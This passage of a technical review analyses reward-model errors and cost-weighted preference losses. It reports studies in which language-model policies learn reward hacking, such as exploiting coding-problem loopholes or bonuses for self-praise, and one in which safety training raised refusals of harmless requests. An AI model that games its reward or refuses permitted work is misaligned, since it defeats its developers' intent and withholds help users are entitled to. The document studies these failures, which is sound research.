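This is an approximation, partly because it ignores how many of the draws are right.

One reward model in their tests scored answers that Meta's Llama 3 8B gave to grade-school mathematics problems. Right answers averaged −2.8 with a standard deviation of 0.7, and wrong ones averaged −4.0 with a standard deviation of about 1.2. For a single problem with these figures, the turnover point n* would be roughly 20. If the wrong answers had a standard deviation of 0.9 instead, n* would be about 66 million. Small errors in estimating the standard deviations can therefore make n* useless as a guide.

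Yano and colleagues tested six reward models on 2,878 pairings of a problem with a model that answered it, using 10,000 answers per pairing. In 71% of cases, right answers had a higher mean reward, but the rewards for wrong answers were more spread out. Overall accuracy still tended to keep rising as more answers were drawn. With one reward model, overall accuracy rose from 33% at 32 draws to 39% at 8,192, while accuracy fell from 16% to 5% on the subset of problems where reward hacking (earning a high reward without doing the task well) occurred. Some of that decline results from how the subset was chosen, but the overall average doesn't show the decline at all.

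A wide spread in the scores of wrong answers is often less dangerous than the formula implies. The standard deviation counts scores below the average the same way as scores above it, but a very low score never wins a selection. In the grade-school example, the scores of wrong answers stretch further below their average than above it.

The turning point also depends on which language model writes the answers. In *Whether or Where?* (2026), the same reward model chose among programs written by each of two language models. Accuracy dropped between the best N and an N of 32, by 1 percentage point for Llama 3 8B and by 18 points for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Wrong programs with very high scores tended to look polished, so a filter for malformed answers would not have caught them.

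### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Best-of-N can select a rare output as soon as it draws one. Reinforcement learning changes the policy in small steps, and an output's current probability affects how fast that probability can grow. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed this in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, using a simplified setting with one prompt. Their policy is a linear softmax. Each output has fixed features whose weighted sum is its logit, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that logit. Training follows the exact gradient of the average reward, whereas real training estimates it from samples.

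If the outputs share no features, the logit of output y changes at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − average reward under the current policy).

Training raises an output's probability when its reward is above average, and raises it faster if the output is already common. If outputs share features, each one's probability also rises or falls with those of similar outputs.

Shang and colleagues use this to sort errors by their effect on true reward:

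- An error is harmful if it scores a bad output above the best one, which can lead to reward hacking. It can also be harmful to give a bad output a middling score if the policy is likelier to write it than the best one, because training may stall there.
- An error is usually benign if the mistaken score is below the average at the start of training, since the output loses probability anyway. The exception is an output that is truly the best. Errors on outputs that the policy almost never writes are benign too.
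- An error can be beneficial if it gives a low score to a mediocre output that would otherwise distract the policy from a better one.

A reward error can also speed up training. Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and all others have a reward of −1. With correct rewards, the mediocre output's logit at first rises about 260 times as fast as the best one's. The policy concentrates on the mediocre output, and then the gradient almost vanishes, which slows the move to the best output. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre output at −1, only the best output's logit rises. Shang and colleagues proved that the time this error saves has no upper limit as the best output's initial probability shrinks.

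They saw a similar effect when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model to satisfy two constraints at once. With half credit for each constraint, the policy sometimes learned only the easier one, but it learned both when it was rewarded only for satisfying both. In other cases, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed. Whether an error helps therefore depends on both the policy and the reward.

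### How long a rare error stays benign

A difference in training time explains why the claim about improbable outputs seems to contradict the previous section, where optimisation finds a rare output with an inflated score.

Proposition 2 of Shang and colleagues considers a learned reward that is wrong only on a set Z of outputs. It compares training on this reward with training on the true one for a time T. At every moment up to T, the two policies differ by at most ε in total variation distance, meaning that no set of outputs differs in probability by more than ε, provided that the initial probability of Z is at most

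2ε / (Δ × exp(10B²T)).

Here Δ is the largest error on Z, and B is the length of the longest feature list, treated as a vector.

If B = 1, Δ = 2 (its largest possible value) and ε = 0.01, Z's initial probability can be at most about one in 2.2 million for T = 1 and one in 49 billion for T = 2. Yet one unit of time is not much training. A policy that starts by choosing equally between an output with reward 1 and one with reward −1 still chooses the better one only 72% of the time at T = 1.

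The proposition gives only a sufficient condition, and rare errors can stay harmless for far longer than it guarantees. Suppose two outputs share no features, and the common one has a learned reward of 0 while the rare one has an undeserved learned reward of 1. If the rare output starts with a probability of one in a million, then under the logit equation its probability stays below 1% for about 500,000 units of time and rises from 1% to 50% in about 54 more units. This error would look harmless for most of the run, even though it would determine the final outcome.

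Results about unlimited optimisation describe where training ends up. In the three-output example from Gans, the exact optimum moves to the worst output as β approaches zero. If the outputs share no features and training has no KL penalty, the best output's logit at first rises 19 times as fast as the worst one's, because the worst one starts with a probability of only 2%. A short run would therefore improve the policy even though the optimum is bad.

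A KL penalty gives separate protection because it changes the policy that training converges to. In the example with two outputs, a β of 0.1 would keep the rare output's probability to about 2% however long training lasted, while a β of 0.05 would let it reach 99.8%.

Experiments with language models support the idea that rare flaws can take a long time to matter. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise, to a language model's grades. The policy began to exploit the bonus between steps 68 and 478 in six of eight runs, and never did in the other two. The researchers suspect that the rewarded features were too rare in those two runs and that the policy would have found them with longer training.

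Apart from the effect of rarity, exploitation began earlier on both datasets when the rewarded feature tended to appear in answers that were good for other reasons. The logit equation predicts this for outputs with shared features, because rewarding good answers also promotes the features that tend to appear in them.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) give stronger evidence against relying on initial frequency. They ran 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes and recorded when each policy began exploiting one in at least half of its attempts. Some policies that cheated more often at the start took longer to reach that point, while others that had hardly cheated reached it quickly. The timing also varied with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem, and it differed between repeated runs with the same settings. Sampling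 may explain part of this variation, since a lucky early discovery can reinforce a rare behaviour more than the exact gradient would.

Earlier training can also change how often a model exploits a reward error, so an error that is harmless for one version of a model may be harmful for the next. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight models learned unaided to exploit a flawed reward. Fine-tuning on about 15,600 examples, 1.2% of which showed the exploit, strongly influenced later reinforcement learning, although Llama 3.1 8B still hardly ever cheated.

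### When the costs are unequal

So far, "benign" has meant that an error barely changes average reward. That is little reassurance if the reward scale is too narrow to reflect how bad the worst outputs are. Shang and colleagues confine rewards to between −1 and 1, so if an ordinary mistake lowers the reward by 0.1, no output can count as more than 20 times as bad. Making room for an output a million times worse would mean shrinking the penalty for the ordinary mistake to two millionths, which would have almost no effect on training.

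The percentile scale of Zhang, Wang and colleagues has the same limitation. Suppose that each of the worst 1% of outputs does a million units of harm, where one unit is the full width of their scale. At a β of 0.1, a policy trained on the correct ranking writes one of these outputs about once in 209,000 responses. Reversing the order within the worst 10%, which looked harmless in the first table, raises this to once in 85,000 and increases the expected harm per response from 4.8 to 11.7 units. Reversing the order within the best 10% adds only 0.01 units, so errors among the worst outputs now matter more than errors among the best.

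Stronger optimisation reverses the result again, because at a β of 0.01 the policy is so unlikely to produce the worst outputs under either ranking that they add almost nothing to expected harm, even at a million units of harm each. Errors at the bottom of the reward scale matter when the trained policy still has some chance of producing those outputs, and errors at the top matter more as optimisation gets stronger.

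A bounded reward also weakens the correction. If a disastrous output has a probability of one in a million and the lowest possible reward of −1, its own term in the logit equation has a magnitude of at most two millionths. With a reward of −1,000,000, that term would be about −1. An exact gradient would then reduce the risk quickly, but a sampled gradient could do nothing until the output appeared in a batch.

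Rubrics used in practice can weight errors on a narrow scale. Zhang, Wang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to weight criteria from 1 to 3, so a mistake that makes an answer completely wrong counts only three times as much as a minor omission. In the rubrics analysed in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 90.2% of the weight rewarded responses for containing something and only 8.6% for avoiding something, so a response could collect nearly all the available reward and still include a dangerous instruction. During training, responses met more of the first kind of criteria (up from 27.6% to 42.5%) but slightly fewer of the second (down from 51.6% to 49.6%).

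High-stakes prompts are a separate issue from the high-reward tail. Every prompt has such a tail, but a bad answer can do great harm on only a few prompts, such as a question about an overdose. Training makes high-scoring outputs more common, but it doesn't make such questions more common.

Fixing reward errors in the high-reward tail on typical prompts may not fix the errors on high-stakes prompts. Suppose a reward model ranks outputs perfectly on 9,999 of 10,000 prompts and in reverse on the last, which is about an overdose. At a β of 0.1, the policy's true reward on that prompt is 0.1 instead of 0.9, but the average over all prompts falls by only 0.00008.

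The two can still interact, because one set of parameters produces the answers to every prompt. If a policy learns from thousands of harmless requests that long, confident answers score well, it may give the same kind of answer to the question about an overdose. The theory of Shang and colleagues cannot represent this because it has only one prompt. Deng and colleagues' simulator, which predicts when cheating will take over, allows for it by letting the outcomes on one problem affect behaviour on others. For training set-ups that were new to the simulator, its prediction of the typical onset was off by 11% on average.

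## How can the cost of a mistake be written into a preference loss?

The ordinary log loss gives a comparison of answers about a drug overdose the same weight as one about a soup recipe. Statisticians and computer scientists first worked out how to change such weights for the simpler problem of sorting cases into two classes. Most of their results carry over to comparisons, but they require knowing the cost of each mistake, which preference data rarely include.

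### Costs in ordinary classification

Consider a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. Treating a healthy patient (a false positive) costs c_FP, failing to treat a sick one (a false negative) costs c_FN, and correct decisions cost nothing. If the probability of disease is p, treating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and not treating has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Treatment is the cheaper choice when

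p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule from a general table of costs. If missing the disease is 99 times as bad as treating needlessly, the threshold for treatment is a 1% chance of disease, so the doctor should treat a patient with a 2% chance of having it.

The threshold can differ from case to case. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank that refuses a card payment gains $20 if the payment was fraudulent and loses $20 if it was genuine. If the bank approves the payment, it loses the whole amount if the payment was fraudulent and earns 2% of it if it was genuine. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment once the probability of fraud reaches about 4%, but a $100 payment only once it reaches about 15%.

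Developers can account for costs during training or afterwards. Elkan proved that giving each negative example 1/99 of its usual weight makes a learner with a built-in threshold of 50% behave as if its threshold were 1%. But reweighting had little effect on the standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods of the time, so Elkan recommended training on the data as they are and applying the costs to the estimated probabilities. The decisions then depend on how accurate those probabilities are near the threshold. With a threshold of 1%, for example, a model that estimates 0.5% when the true probability is 2% makes the wrong decision.

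The log loss already contains an assumption about costs. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, studied proper scoring rules, which are losses whose expected value is lowest when a forecaster reports the true probability. Let L_t be the loss from a decision with threshold t, where a false positive costs t and a false negative costs 1 − t. Building on an older theorem, they showed that essentially every proper scoring rule is a mixture of these losses:

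loss = ∫₀¹ L_t × ω(t) dt.

The function ω sets the weight on each threshold. Accuracy puts all the weight on a threshold of 50%, and squared error weights every threshold equally. For the log loss, ω(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at 50% and about 101 at 1%, so a 1% threshold gets about 25 times the weight of a 50% threshold.

This emphasis on extremes may cause a model to classify badly at both ends of the scale if it is too rigid to match the true probabilities everywhere. If the costs are roughly known, developers can choose an ω that peaks around the relevant threshold. Buja and colleagues expected this to help mainly rigid models, such as linear ones.

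"Sick" and "healthy" have fixed meanings, but the order of responses in a comparison is arbitrary, and swapping the two responses turns t into 1 − t. Unequal costs therefore make sense only if something other than position distinguishes the responses, such as a dangerous dose in one of them. The function ω is also the same for every prompt, so it can't make one prompt matter more than another.

### Two ways to weight a comparison

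Let q be the share of judges who prefer response y₁ to y₂, and let p be the share that the reward model predicts. If developers multiply the loss on this pair by w, the expected loss is

w × [−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)].

This loss is lowest at p = q for any positive w. A weight that depends only on the pair, such as one for the stakes of the prompt, therefore leaves the optimal p unchanged. The weight matters only if the reward model can't match q on every pair or the data are finite.

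A reward model that can't tell two kinds of pair apart must predict the same probability for both. In a hypothetical example, 80% of judges prefer the longer answer in common pairs, but only 10% do in rare pairs, which make up one pair in 1,000. Without weights, the best single prediction is that 79.9% of judges prefer the longer answer. A weight of 1,000 on the rare pairs lowers it to 45%, and a weight of 10,000 lowers it to 16%. Raising the weight makes the prediction more accurate for the rare pairs but less accurate for the common ones. A reward model that could tell the two kinds apart would predict 80% and 10% with any weights.

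With finite data, giving a comparison a weight of 1,000 has the same effect on the average loss as adding 999 copies of it. The copies make the model fit that comparison more closely, but they contain no new information, and they amplify a wrong label as much as a right one. How much such weights change large trained networks is an empirical question.

A weight that depends on which response won does change the ideal answer. Suppose developers multiply the loss by a when y₁ wins and by b when y₂ wins. The expected loss becomes

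−aq log p − b(1 − q) log(1 − p).

Setting its derivative to zero gives aq/p = b(1 − q)/(1 − p), and so

p = aq / (aq + b(1 − q)).

Suppose y₁ is the cautious answer to a question about drug doses, 40% of judges prefer it (q = 0.4), and a = 9 and b = 1. Then p is 3.6/4.2, or about 0.857, so the reward model ranks the cautious answer higher even though most judges chose the other one. It does so for any such pair with q above 10%, which is Elkan's threshold for costs of 1 and 9.

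The same result in log-odds is

log(p/(1 − p)) = log(q/(1 − q)) + log(a/b).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the left-hand side is the difference between the two rewards, so the weights add log(a/b) to that difference. If each response has its own cost s(y), and log(a/b) = s(y₂) − s(y₁), then weighting the loss subtracts s(y) from the fitted reward, apart from a constant.

The reward difference shifts by the natural logarithm of a/b, so even a million-to-one weight shifts it by only 13.8. The effect on the policy also depends on β, the strength of the KL penalty. At the exact optimum, the weights multiply the odds of y₁ against y₂ by (a/b)^(1/β). A 9-to-1 weight therefore multiplies those odds by 9 when β is 1, but by about 3.5 billion when β is 0.1. So setting a/b to the ratio of two harms doesn't by itself make the policy trade them off at that ratio.

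Some sensible-looking weights don't correspond to any set of penalties on individual responses. Suppose three responses have harms of 0, 9 and 99, and the loss is multiplied by one plus the difference in harm whenever the less harmful response wins. The weights are then 10 for the first against the second, 91 for the second against the third, and 100 for the first against the third. A single penalty per response could reproduce these weights only if the last were the product of the other two, which is 910, so the reward model can only fit a compromise among the three.

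Also, no finite weight can overturn a unanimous judgement. If q is 0, then p is 0 for every finite a, because the data contain no case in which the cautious response won. Developers could instead follow Elkan's advice by fitting the reward model to unweighted comparisons and subtracting a penalty afterwards. This does not have the same limitation, and it would let them revise the penalty without refitting the model. Other developers train a separate cost model and limit the policy's expected cost. Each approach needs some source for the costs.

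### What a binary choice leaves out

The Bradley–Terry model measures how strong a preference is by how consistently judges agree. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates why this is a problem with two pairs of responses. The worse response has an obvious spelling error in one pair and gives dangerous medical advice in the other. In both pairs, judges would choose the better response almost every time, so the model would treat the two improvements as equally large.

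The less serious error can even get the larger reward gap. If 99.9% of judges notice a spelling error but only 99% notice dangerous advice, because noticing it takes some knowledge, the reward gap is 6.9 for the spelling error and 4.6 for the dangerous advice. Most datasets also contain only one judgement per pair, so the reward model has to estimate agreement from similar pairs.

Whitfill and Slocum proved that no algorithm that learns only from which response is better for each prompt can always find the model its developers would prefer. Their proof uses two models that differ on two prompts, with each model better on one of them. One developer cares more about the first prompt and another about the second. Both agree on which response is better for each prompt, so their comparison data are identical. Any algorithm must therefore give both developers the same model, which is the wrong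 choice for one of them.

The argument assumes that improving answers to some prompts makes others worse, because a model that gave the best answer to every prompt would suit both developers. Such trade-offs seem to occur in training. In one run that Whitfill and Slocum tracked, the overall loss fell while 27 of 100 held-out comparisons ended with a higher loss than at the start. The theorem is also about succeeding for every possible set of preferences, so it doesn't rule out good results where agreement happens to correlate with importance. Spelling and drug doses are a reason to doubt that agreement correlates with importance where the stakes are highest.

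### Asking judges how much better

Many datasets also record whether the preferred response was slightly better, better or significantly better. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three common ways to put these grades into the log loss. In the table, Δ is the reward of the preferred response minus that of the other. The last two columns give the reward gap that minimises each expected loss for a pair in which 80% of judges call y₁ significantly better.

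| Loss | Form | Gap if the other 20% call y₂ significantly better | Gap if they call it slightly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | −log σ(Δ) | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Margin | −log σ(Δ − m), with m from 0 to 3 | 4.10 | 4.11 |
| Scaled | −m log σ(Δ), with m from 1 to 3 | 1.39 | 2.48 |
| Soft label | log loss with a target probability from 0.65 to 0.95 | 1.21 | 1.45 |

When both sides use the same grade, scaling the loss only weights the pair, so the gap stays at 1.39. When the grades differ, scaling weights the outcomes 3 to 1 and adds log 3 to the gap. A margin widens the gap in both cases. A soft label limits the gap, since even unanimous top grades give a target probability of only 0.95, which is a gap of 2.9. Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose these margins, multipliers and targets by intuition, without any model of how judges assign grades.

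Their alternative uses ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. It places thresholds along the scale of reward differences. The probability that a judge gives y₁ at least grade k is σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂) − ζ_k), where ζ_k is the threshold for that grade. The loss is the negative log probability of the recorded grade. Training fits the thresholds together with the rewards, and a penalty on the thresholds stops both from growing without limit.

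Afsharrad and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B as a reward model on HelpSteer2, a dataset with seven grades from −3 to +3. On the RewardBench test, their ordinal model misranked 282 pairs, compared with 433 for a Bradley–Terry model that ignored the grades. In the misranked pairs, the worse response outscored the better one by an average of 3.827 under the Bradley–Terry model and 0.501 under the ordinal model. The researchers present this as an 87% reduction in the severity of errors.

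The fall in the number of errors is good evidence for using grades, but the fall in the average lead is not. Each model's leads are in its own raw reward units, and Afsharrad and colleagues describe no rescaling. The penalty on the thresholds also holds down the ordinal model's rewards. Dividing all the Bradley–Terry model's rewards by 7.6 would reduce its average lead to 0.5 without correcting any of its 433 errors. Even on a common scale, the lead would measure how confidently a model was wrong, not how much harm the mistake would do.

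The ordinal methods had a smaller advantage over the three losses that also use grades and over two of Afsharrad and colleagues' own variants. The best ordinal method had the highest average score in 7 of 12 comparisons across two benchmarks, two datasets and three base models. It came first on RewardBench's safety questions in 2 of 6. In another test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved every training grade one step up or down at random, and the RewardBench average rose only from 0.843 to 0.846, so the ranking score is weak evidence about the learned strengths.

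Grades are easy for judges to give, since they only have to pick from a longer list. But "significantly better" has no upper limit, so correcting a lethal dose can get the same grade as replacing a useless answer. Judges also grade the difference between two responses to the same prompt, and they have no instructions to use the grades consistently across prompts with different stakes.

### Ratings without a separate reward model

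Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model. In place of the reward, it uses β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which equals, up to a constant for each prompt, the reward for which the policy π would be optimal. The DPO loss is −log σ(G), where G is the value of this log-ratio term for the preferred response minus its value for the other response.

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, add numerical ratings to this loss. Write g for the rating of the preferred response minus the rating of the other. Their RDPO loss is

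−log σ(G − κg),

where κ is larger the more the developers trust the ratings. For a given pair, the minimiser adds κ times the rating difference to the log-odds of the judges' choice. That is the same shift as weighting the two outcomes by a and b with log(a/b) equal to κ times the rating difference. But RDPO makes the shift directly, without enormous weights.

A second version, ML-RDPO, keeps the DPO loss and adds (g − G)²/(2V), where a smaller V gives the ratings more weight. It assumes that rating differences are normally distributed and are independent of the judges' choices once the prompt and responses are fixed. Its advantage is that the ratings and the choices can come from different examples.

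Ratings should help most when rewards vary widely. Choices barely distinguish a reward gap of 6 from one of 10, because judges are almost unanimous in both cases. In the standard guarantee for DPO, the number of comparisons needed grows with exp(4R), where R is the largest possible reward. Raising R from 1 to 5 multiplies that factor by almost nine million. Viano and colleagues proved that sufficiently accurate ratings remove this exponential dependence.

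But "accurate" here means only that rating differences are close on average to the differences in the judges' underlying Bradley–Terry reward, so ratings could be badly wrong on rare prompts and still qualify. If a rater gave the lethal dose an extremely low score because of its consequences, any departure from the Bradley–Terry reward would count as a rating error under the theory.

Ratings can come from a model instead of people, as in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied them. In tests with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, RDPO had the highest average win rate against the starting model on two general chat benchmarks, and ML-RDPO came second. Neither benchmark gives more weight to more harmful mistakes.

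### Safety labels and severity

A more direct way to mark costly responses is to ask annotators whether each one is safe. SafeDPO, a variant of DPO, needs this yes-or-no label for both responses as well as the usual preference. As Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, describe it, SafeDPO discards any pair in which both responses are unsafe. If judges preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, it reverses the preference. It then trains on

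−log σ(G − M(h_l − h_w)),

where h is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, w and l mark the winner and loser after any reversal, and M is a fixed margin. The margin applies only to pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, and *BSO* (2026) calls it a heuristic addition that does not follow from the training objective.

The reversal has a larger effect than the margin. It makes the safe response the winner of every mixed pair, which is the limit of an outcome weight as a/b goes to infinity. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the gap widens, with or without a margin, so M changes how strongly training separates the two responses but not the optimum. The reversal solves the problem of unanimous judges who prefer the unsafe response. The drawback is that a mild insult and instructions for a poison get the same label and margin. Discarding pairs with two unsafe responses also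 loses the information about which was worse.

Cherednichenko and Klypa compared DPO and SafeDPO across eight model families, using a preference dataset built for safety training. Both methods made models much less likely to comply with harmful requests, but the models also refused more harmless requests and gave worse answers in general. SafeDPO's safety margin can't fully explain these effects, because plain DPO has no such margin. Cherednichenko and Klypa also used the comparison to promote their own competing method.

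In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) try to capture degrees of harm without new human labels. Their reward model takes a written safety policy as input along with the conversation. For a category such as violence, a language model lists the kinds of violation and sorts them by severity. It then writes a series of policies, from a lenient one that bans only the most severe kind to strict ones that ban nearly all of them, so more severe violations break more of the policies.

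Jiang and colleagues keep a pair of policies only if they are confident that the stricter one flags at least 95% of the conversations the more lenient one flags. They then use a Bradley–Terry loss with a margin to train the reward model to separate the two policies' scores for the same response. When they checked 100 of the retained pairs by hand, 85 had the intended order of strictness.

However, that filter tests strictness, not severity. If the language model had sorted the violations from mildest to most severe, each longer list of bans would still contain the shorter ones, and the pairs would pass just as easily. The severity order therefore depends on the language model's judgement. Even a correct order would show only which violations are worse, while a cost-weighted loss requires a measure of how much worse they are.

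### Putting a price on the difference

Whitfill and Slocum collected numbers that developers can compare across prompts. They asked annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. The reward model then minimises

(r(y₁) − r(y₂) − v)²,

where v is the stated payment for having y₁ instead of y₂. The slope of this loss grows with the size of the error, so a comparison with a price of 1,000 can move the rewards far more than one with a price of 1, which the bounded slope of the log loss doesn't allow. A misplaced decimal point in a payment has the same leverage.

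Five annotators put hypothetical prices on more than 25,000 pairs of responses and reported that each pair took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain choice. Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each annotator's prices by their standard deviation to put them on a common scale. They also prove that maximising the resulting reward yields the most preferred model available if the data are complete and a dollar is worth the same whatever it buys.

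To test this, they set up 401 cases in which two models differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could say which model they preferred overall. Training on prices favoured the annotators' choice in 90% of cases, and DPO did so in 83%. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each method. The price-trained model favoured the preferred response in 51.6% of held-out pairs, and the DPO model did so in 51.1%. When the pairs were weighted by price, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The price-trained model did worse on pairs that differed only in style, at 55.6% against 66.7%, a trade-off that cost weighting should produce.

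The prices still varied far less than the 100,000-to-1 ratio in the earlier example. Their distribution had thin tails, so very large values were rare. Whitfill and Slocum show one pair priced at 6.34 and another at 0.13, a ratio of about 49. In the higher-priced pair, someone had asked about common data structures, and the worse response was a spreadsheet error message.

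## Does training on a cost-weighted loss reduce costly mistakes?

Weighting the loss makes some mistakes count for more during training, but the trained model may still make them. Weights tend to help when a model is too simple to fit all its data, but with large, flexible models they often do little, and in some experiments they made results worse. Most of this evidence comes from classifiers, which sort images or sensor readings into categories. Weights have been tested on reward models in only a few experiments.

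### When a model can't fit everything

A straight line fitted to curved data must be wrong somewhere, and the weights in the loss determine where. Weighting helps most when a model can't avoid mistakes, as here, because it can shift them to where they do less harm.

*Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (Ferzana, 2026) tested cost-weighted training on a simulated robot crossing an arena with obstacles. Classifiers used one second of sensor data to predict whether the robot would fail in the next five seconds. Straying from the route had a cost of 1, passing within 0.8 metres of an obstacle had a cost of 5, and a collision had a cost of 25. Each example's weight was 1 plus twice its cost, so a near-miss counted 11 times as much as normal driving.

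In 2,000 simulated runs, logistic regression, a linear model, caught 85.1% of near-misses without weighting and 98.5% with it. Weighting also reduced the cost of the failures the model missed from 1,940 units to 313. XGBoost, a much more flexible model, had little left to gain because the failures it missed cost only 24 units without weighting. Weighting reduced that to 7.

Logistic regression also raised more false alarms, in 33% of normal cases instead of 14%. It ranked a random failure above a random normal case 93.4% of the time, down from 94.3%. These results suggest that the weights mainly made the model raise alarms more readily, which a lower alarm threshold can also do. Ferzana compared two weighting schemes at the same false-alarm rate and found almost no difference (98.4% and 98.6% of near-misses caught), but did not compare weighted with unweighted training this way.

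The robot never collided in those runs, so Ferzana built a second simulation with a less careful controller, in which 108 of 600 runs ended in a collision. Weighting raised the share of collision cases caught from 85.0% to 96.6%, but false alarms also rose, from 24% to 41%. A scheme that also increased the weights near obstacles, at high speed and when sensors were noisy caught 98.4% of collision cases but gave false alarms in 80% of normal cases.

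### Choosing and learning

An alternative to weighting the loss is to train without weights and apply the costs to the model's probabilities afterwards. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, compared the two and found that adjusting afterwards gave better results, even when they scored both methods on the weighted loss.

One explanation distinguishes two things that a loss controls: learning, which is how well the model comes to tell sick patients from healthy ones, and choosing, which is how it turns what it has learned into an output. Suppose that missing pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and that training weights pneumonia cases accordingly. The output that minimises the weighted loss is then 92% for an X-ray with a 10% chance of pneumonia, and 99% for one with a 50% chance. This helps with choosing, because the model errs towards pneumonia. But it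 gives very different X-rays nearly the same output, so the loss barely falls when the model learns to tell them apart.

For example, suppose a model finds a feature that splits a group of X-rays with a 50% chance of pneumonia into two equal groups with chances of 30% and 70%. The ordinary log loss on those X-rays falls by 0.082. With 99-to-1 weights, scaled so that the two weights average 1, it falls by only 0.0034, about a twenty-fifth as much. Raising both weights together doesn't help, because developers would have to lower the learning rate to match.

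This alone doesn't show that weighting must do worse. With these costs, the threshold for treatment is a 1% chance, so the split changes no decision. Near that threshold, the two losses reward sharper probabilities about equally, and below it the weighted loss rewards them more. Autor and colleagues accept that weighted training could be better where early learning is very easy. Weighting does harm if features a model would have learned from clearer cases also help with borderline ones, and only experiments can show whether they do.

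Autor and colleagues trained a 121-layer network on 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one disease or none. They also fine-tuned an image model on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs. In each experiment, they gave one class 99 times the weight of the others. They ran every version five times and averaged the best result from each run. Utility is the weighted score for correct classifications, so higher is better.

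| Class with 99 times the weight | Weighted loss, weights in training | Weighted loss, adjusted afterwards | Utility, weights in training | Utility, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (a shadow on the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
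| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Adjusting afterwards gave a lower average loss in all six cases, and in every case but infiltration its worst run beat the best run of weighted training. The evidence on utility is weaker, with no gain for cardiomegaly or infiltration and a tiny one for cats. Even the pneumonia result depends on only about 55 test images, because about 0.3% of the X-rays showed pneumonia. Autor and colleagues also used the test data to pick each run's best point, though both methods had that advantage.

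Ignoring the costs was worse than either method. On pneumonia, the unweighted model did significantly worse than weighted training before Autor and colleagues adjusted its outputs, but not after.

Part of the result may have a simpler statistical explanation. The training set had about 190 pneumonia images among 64,000. With 99-to-1 weights, those few images cause most of the noise in the average loss. By a standard formula from survey statistics, the weighted average is only about as precise as an unweighted average of 3,500 images. Autor and colleagues reject a related explanation because it would predict that the raw outputs of unweighted training beat weighted training. That objection seems weak, because the raw outputs ignore the costs, and they do beat weighted training once adjusted for them.

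The effect may also be smaller for preference comparisons, which have only two outcomes. Three of the same researchers studied a two-class version of the pneumonia task and found differences that were statistically significant but too small to matter much.

### Weights that wear off

A second difficulty is that cost weights have little effect when a network can fit all its training data, because avoiding one training mistake then doesn't require accepting another.

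In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained networks to tell cats from dogs with weights as extreme as 256 to 1. Early in training, the share of test images that a network labelled as dogs depended heavily on the weights, but after enough passes through the data, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. Flipping 5% of the training labels did not change this, because the networks could fit the wrong labels too. Penalizing large parameters preserved some of the weights' effect, but how much partly depended on the strength of the penalty.

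Under the log loss, a cost weight matters less as training continues if the model can fit every comparison. Once the preferred response leads by a large amount Δ, the loss on that comparison is close to e^(−Δ), so multiplying the loss by 100 has the same effect as reducing Δ by 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100. Training keeps increasing all the leads, while this shift stays at 4.6. The effect of the fixed margins in some preference losses should fade in the same way, since adding a margin of m when the lead is large is about the same as multiplying the loss by e^m.

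Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that if a line separates the two classes perfectly, importance weights affect how fast a linear classifier converges but not the solution it converges to. Convergence is very slow, because the proven bound on the remaining distance shrinks in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, and halving the bound therefore requires squaring the number of steps. If no line separates the classes, the weights do affect the final solution. In preference data, contradictory judgements of the same pair would make the classes inseparable, but most datasets have only one judgement per pair.

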